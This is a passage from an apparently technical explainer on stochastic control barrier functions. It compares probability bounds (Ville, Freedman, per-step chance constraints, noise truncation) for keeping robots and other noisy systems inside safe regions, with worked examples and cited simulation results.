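The bound gives a guarantee over an unlimited horizon when $\alpha = 1$, but not when $\alpha$ is below 1, because it then tends to one as $K$ grows. For example, if the walker stopped for good on reaching position 10, the average of $h$ would never fall, and the chance of ever reaching position 0 from position 5 would be at most $5/9$, compared with a true chance of one half. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) reports that the earliest stochastic barrier methods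 addressed this unlimited case, and that conditions allowing the barrier to worsen a little at each step came later, for finite horizons.

### From the bound to a controller

A controller that enforces the average condition has to compute the average of $h$ over the noise. Many controllers evaluate $h$ at the average next position as a shortcut. On a path 1 metre wide, let $h = 0.25 - y^2$, where $y$ is the distance from the centre line in metres. If noise moves the robot sideways with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the average of $h$ is 0.01 lower than $h$ at the average position, so the shortcut overstates safety. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction, computed from the curvature of $h$ and the variance of the noise, before they check the condition.

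In one simulation, the proposed input would have driven a moving mass into the wall of a square. Across 500 runs, a filter that accounted for the noise allowed fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it. In another simulation, a four-legged robot walked a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide, 50 times with each of three controllers. The filter that accounted for noise again had the fewest and smallest violations, compared with an ordinary barrier filter and a controller without any safety mechanism. Some violations remained, as expected from the theory, and the calculated bound for the moving mass was far above the observed frequency.

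### Using more than the average

Ville's inequality uses only the average of $h$ and an upper limit on it. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace it with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the size of the noise. Let $b$ be the furthest that $h$ can fall below its predicted average in one step, and $v$ the largest variance of $h$ in one step. The chance of a violation within $K$ steps is then at most

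$$\left(\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda + \xi^2}\right)^{\lambda + \xi^2} e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha^K h(x_0)}{b}, \quad \xi^2 = \frac{vK}{b^2}.$$

For the walker, $b$ and $v$ are both 1. With $\alpha = 17/18$, the new bound for 5 steps is 47%. Ville's inequality gives 67%, and the true value is 3%. For 10 steps, the new bound is 79%, slightly worse than Ville's 75%. The paper proves that Freedman's bound is tighter when the accumulated variance is small relative to $\lambda$ and the system does not start too close to the maximum of $h$.

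The new bound also doesn't require $h$ to have an upper limit, so an engineer can use the distance to an obstacle, which has no maximum, as $h$. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames did this for a simplified model of a two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle, and compared the bound with 5,000 simulated runs.

Another test compares a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. A number starts at zero, and each step shrinks it by 1% and adds a random disturbance between −1 and 1. The worst sequence of disturbances can take it to −63 within 100 steps and arbitrarily close to −100 in the long run. If the disturbance has a variance of one third at each step, a version of the Freedman bound limits the chance of the number falling below −30 within 100 steps to about 3%. This bound is very conservative, since the true chance is less than one in a billion, but the worst-case guarantee puts no limit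 on that chance.

In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) require the original condition, $h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha h(x_k)$, to hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$ at each step, rather than on average. The probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is then at least $(1-\delta)^H$, so a 95% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00005.

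Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the noise. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance of $h(x_{k+1}) - \alpha h(x_k)$, the mean must be at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations above zero. That is 3 standard deviations for $\delta = 0.1$ and about 32 for $\delta = 0.001$. If the engineer also knows that the quantity is Gaussian, 1.3 and 3.1 standard deviations are enough. Other versions of the method use recorded disturbances instead of a known mean and variance, and their guarantees hold with a stated confidence.

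In simulations of a robot in a corridor, Mestres and colleagues set $\delta = 0.1$ for 20 steps, which guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe. Violations occurred in far fewer than the permitted 88% of the 400 runs per setting. The more cautious methods ran out of permissible inputs at lower noise levels. The version based on the mean alone ran out at a standard deviation of 0.03, while one that used 113 recorded disturbances ran out at 0.21. The older filter based on averages ran out at 0.25, but it did not meet the prescribed safety level.

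In another experiment, a real four-legged robot walked over a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. It kept sliding out of the permitted strip, both without a filter and with one that ignored the noise. With a filter built from 5,000 recorded steps, it did clearly better but still left the strip on one in five runs.

### Why Gaussian noise leaves no certainty

A Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large. If it acts on every coordinate of the state, the system can move from any state to any region of nonzero volume, so the removal rule discards every state in its first round. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* gives a small example in which the next position is the controller's input plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the safe region lies between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, which is zero, the system leaves the safe region with probability 32% at each step and has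 only a 2% chance of staying inside for ten steps.

Mestres and colleagues state as a general rule that unbounded noise drives the system out of the safe region with probability one. This is true for a bounded region where the noise can push the system out from any point, but not in general. A robot that moves a metre further from a cliff at every step, with Gaussian errors of 10 centimetres, will very probably never fall, though this isn't certain, because its risk of falling shrinks quickly as it moves away. A system can even be certain to stay safe if the noise vanishes at the boundary of the region or never affects the coordinate that matters for safety.

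### Truncating the noise

One response is to choose a bounded set $D$ that contains nearly all disturbances and to design for the worst case within it. If $D$ is also closed, the equivalence for compact disturbances applies to the truncated model. But the real noise falls outside $D$ with some probability $q$ at each step, and the engineer has to put that probability back. If all $K$ disturbances lie in $D$, the system stays safe, so the chance of a violation is at most

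$$1 - (1-q)^K \ \le\ Kq.$$

For one-dimensional Gaussian noise and 10,000 steps, the result depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations | Chance of exceeding it per step | Bound over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.000000002 | 0.002% |

With a wider cut-off, the controller must also correct larger disturbances. Suppose a cart must stay within 10 centimetres of the middle of a track. Noise moves it with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, and the motor can correct at most 5 centimetres per step. With a cut-off at 5 centimetres, the motor can always undo the worst disturbance, so every position within the limit is safe. With a cut-off at 6, the worst disturbances can push the cart 1 centimetre closer to the limit at every step even with the motor at full power, so the kernel is empty. The best guarantee this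 method can give is therefore the 0.6% in the table.

The cart's true risk is less than one in a billion billion. A disturbance of 5.5 centimetres is harmless to a cart near the middle, but the calculation counts it as a violation. The kernel is empty far more because of the method and the Gaussian tail than because of any danger to the cart.

Real disturbances are not exactly Gaussian, and this can matter more than the looseness of the bound. Wind has some maximum force, which may justify a physical limit on $D$, but the tail of a curve fitted to ordinary days is poor evidence of how strong a storm can be. Keeping the total risk over 10,000 steps below 1% requires a $q$ of at most one in a million. If the engineer relies on records alone, the rule of three implies that establishing this with 95% confidence takes 3 million recorded disturbances, all inside $D$.

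The same accounting works for measurement errors. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, control a system whose state they know only through noisy sensors. They estimate the state with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining a model with measurements. The estimate's error is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so they choose a distance that the error stays within for the whole run, except with a small probability. They shrink the safe region to allow for errors up to that distance and apply the average condition to the estimate. If the estimate leaves the smaller region with probability at most 2%, and the error exceeds the chosen distance with probability at most 1%, the true state leaves the safe region with probability at most 3%. The 1% covers the whole run, so they add it only once. A longer run gives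 the error more chances to be large, so keeping the figure at 1% requires a larger distance, which shrinks the region further.
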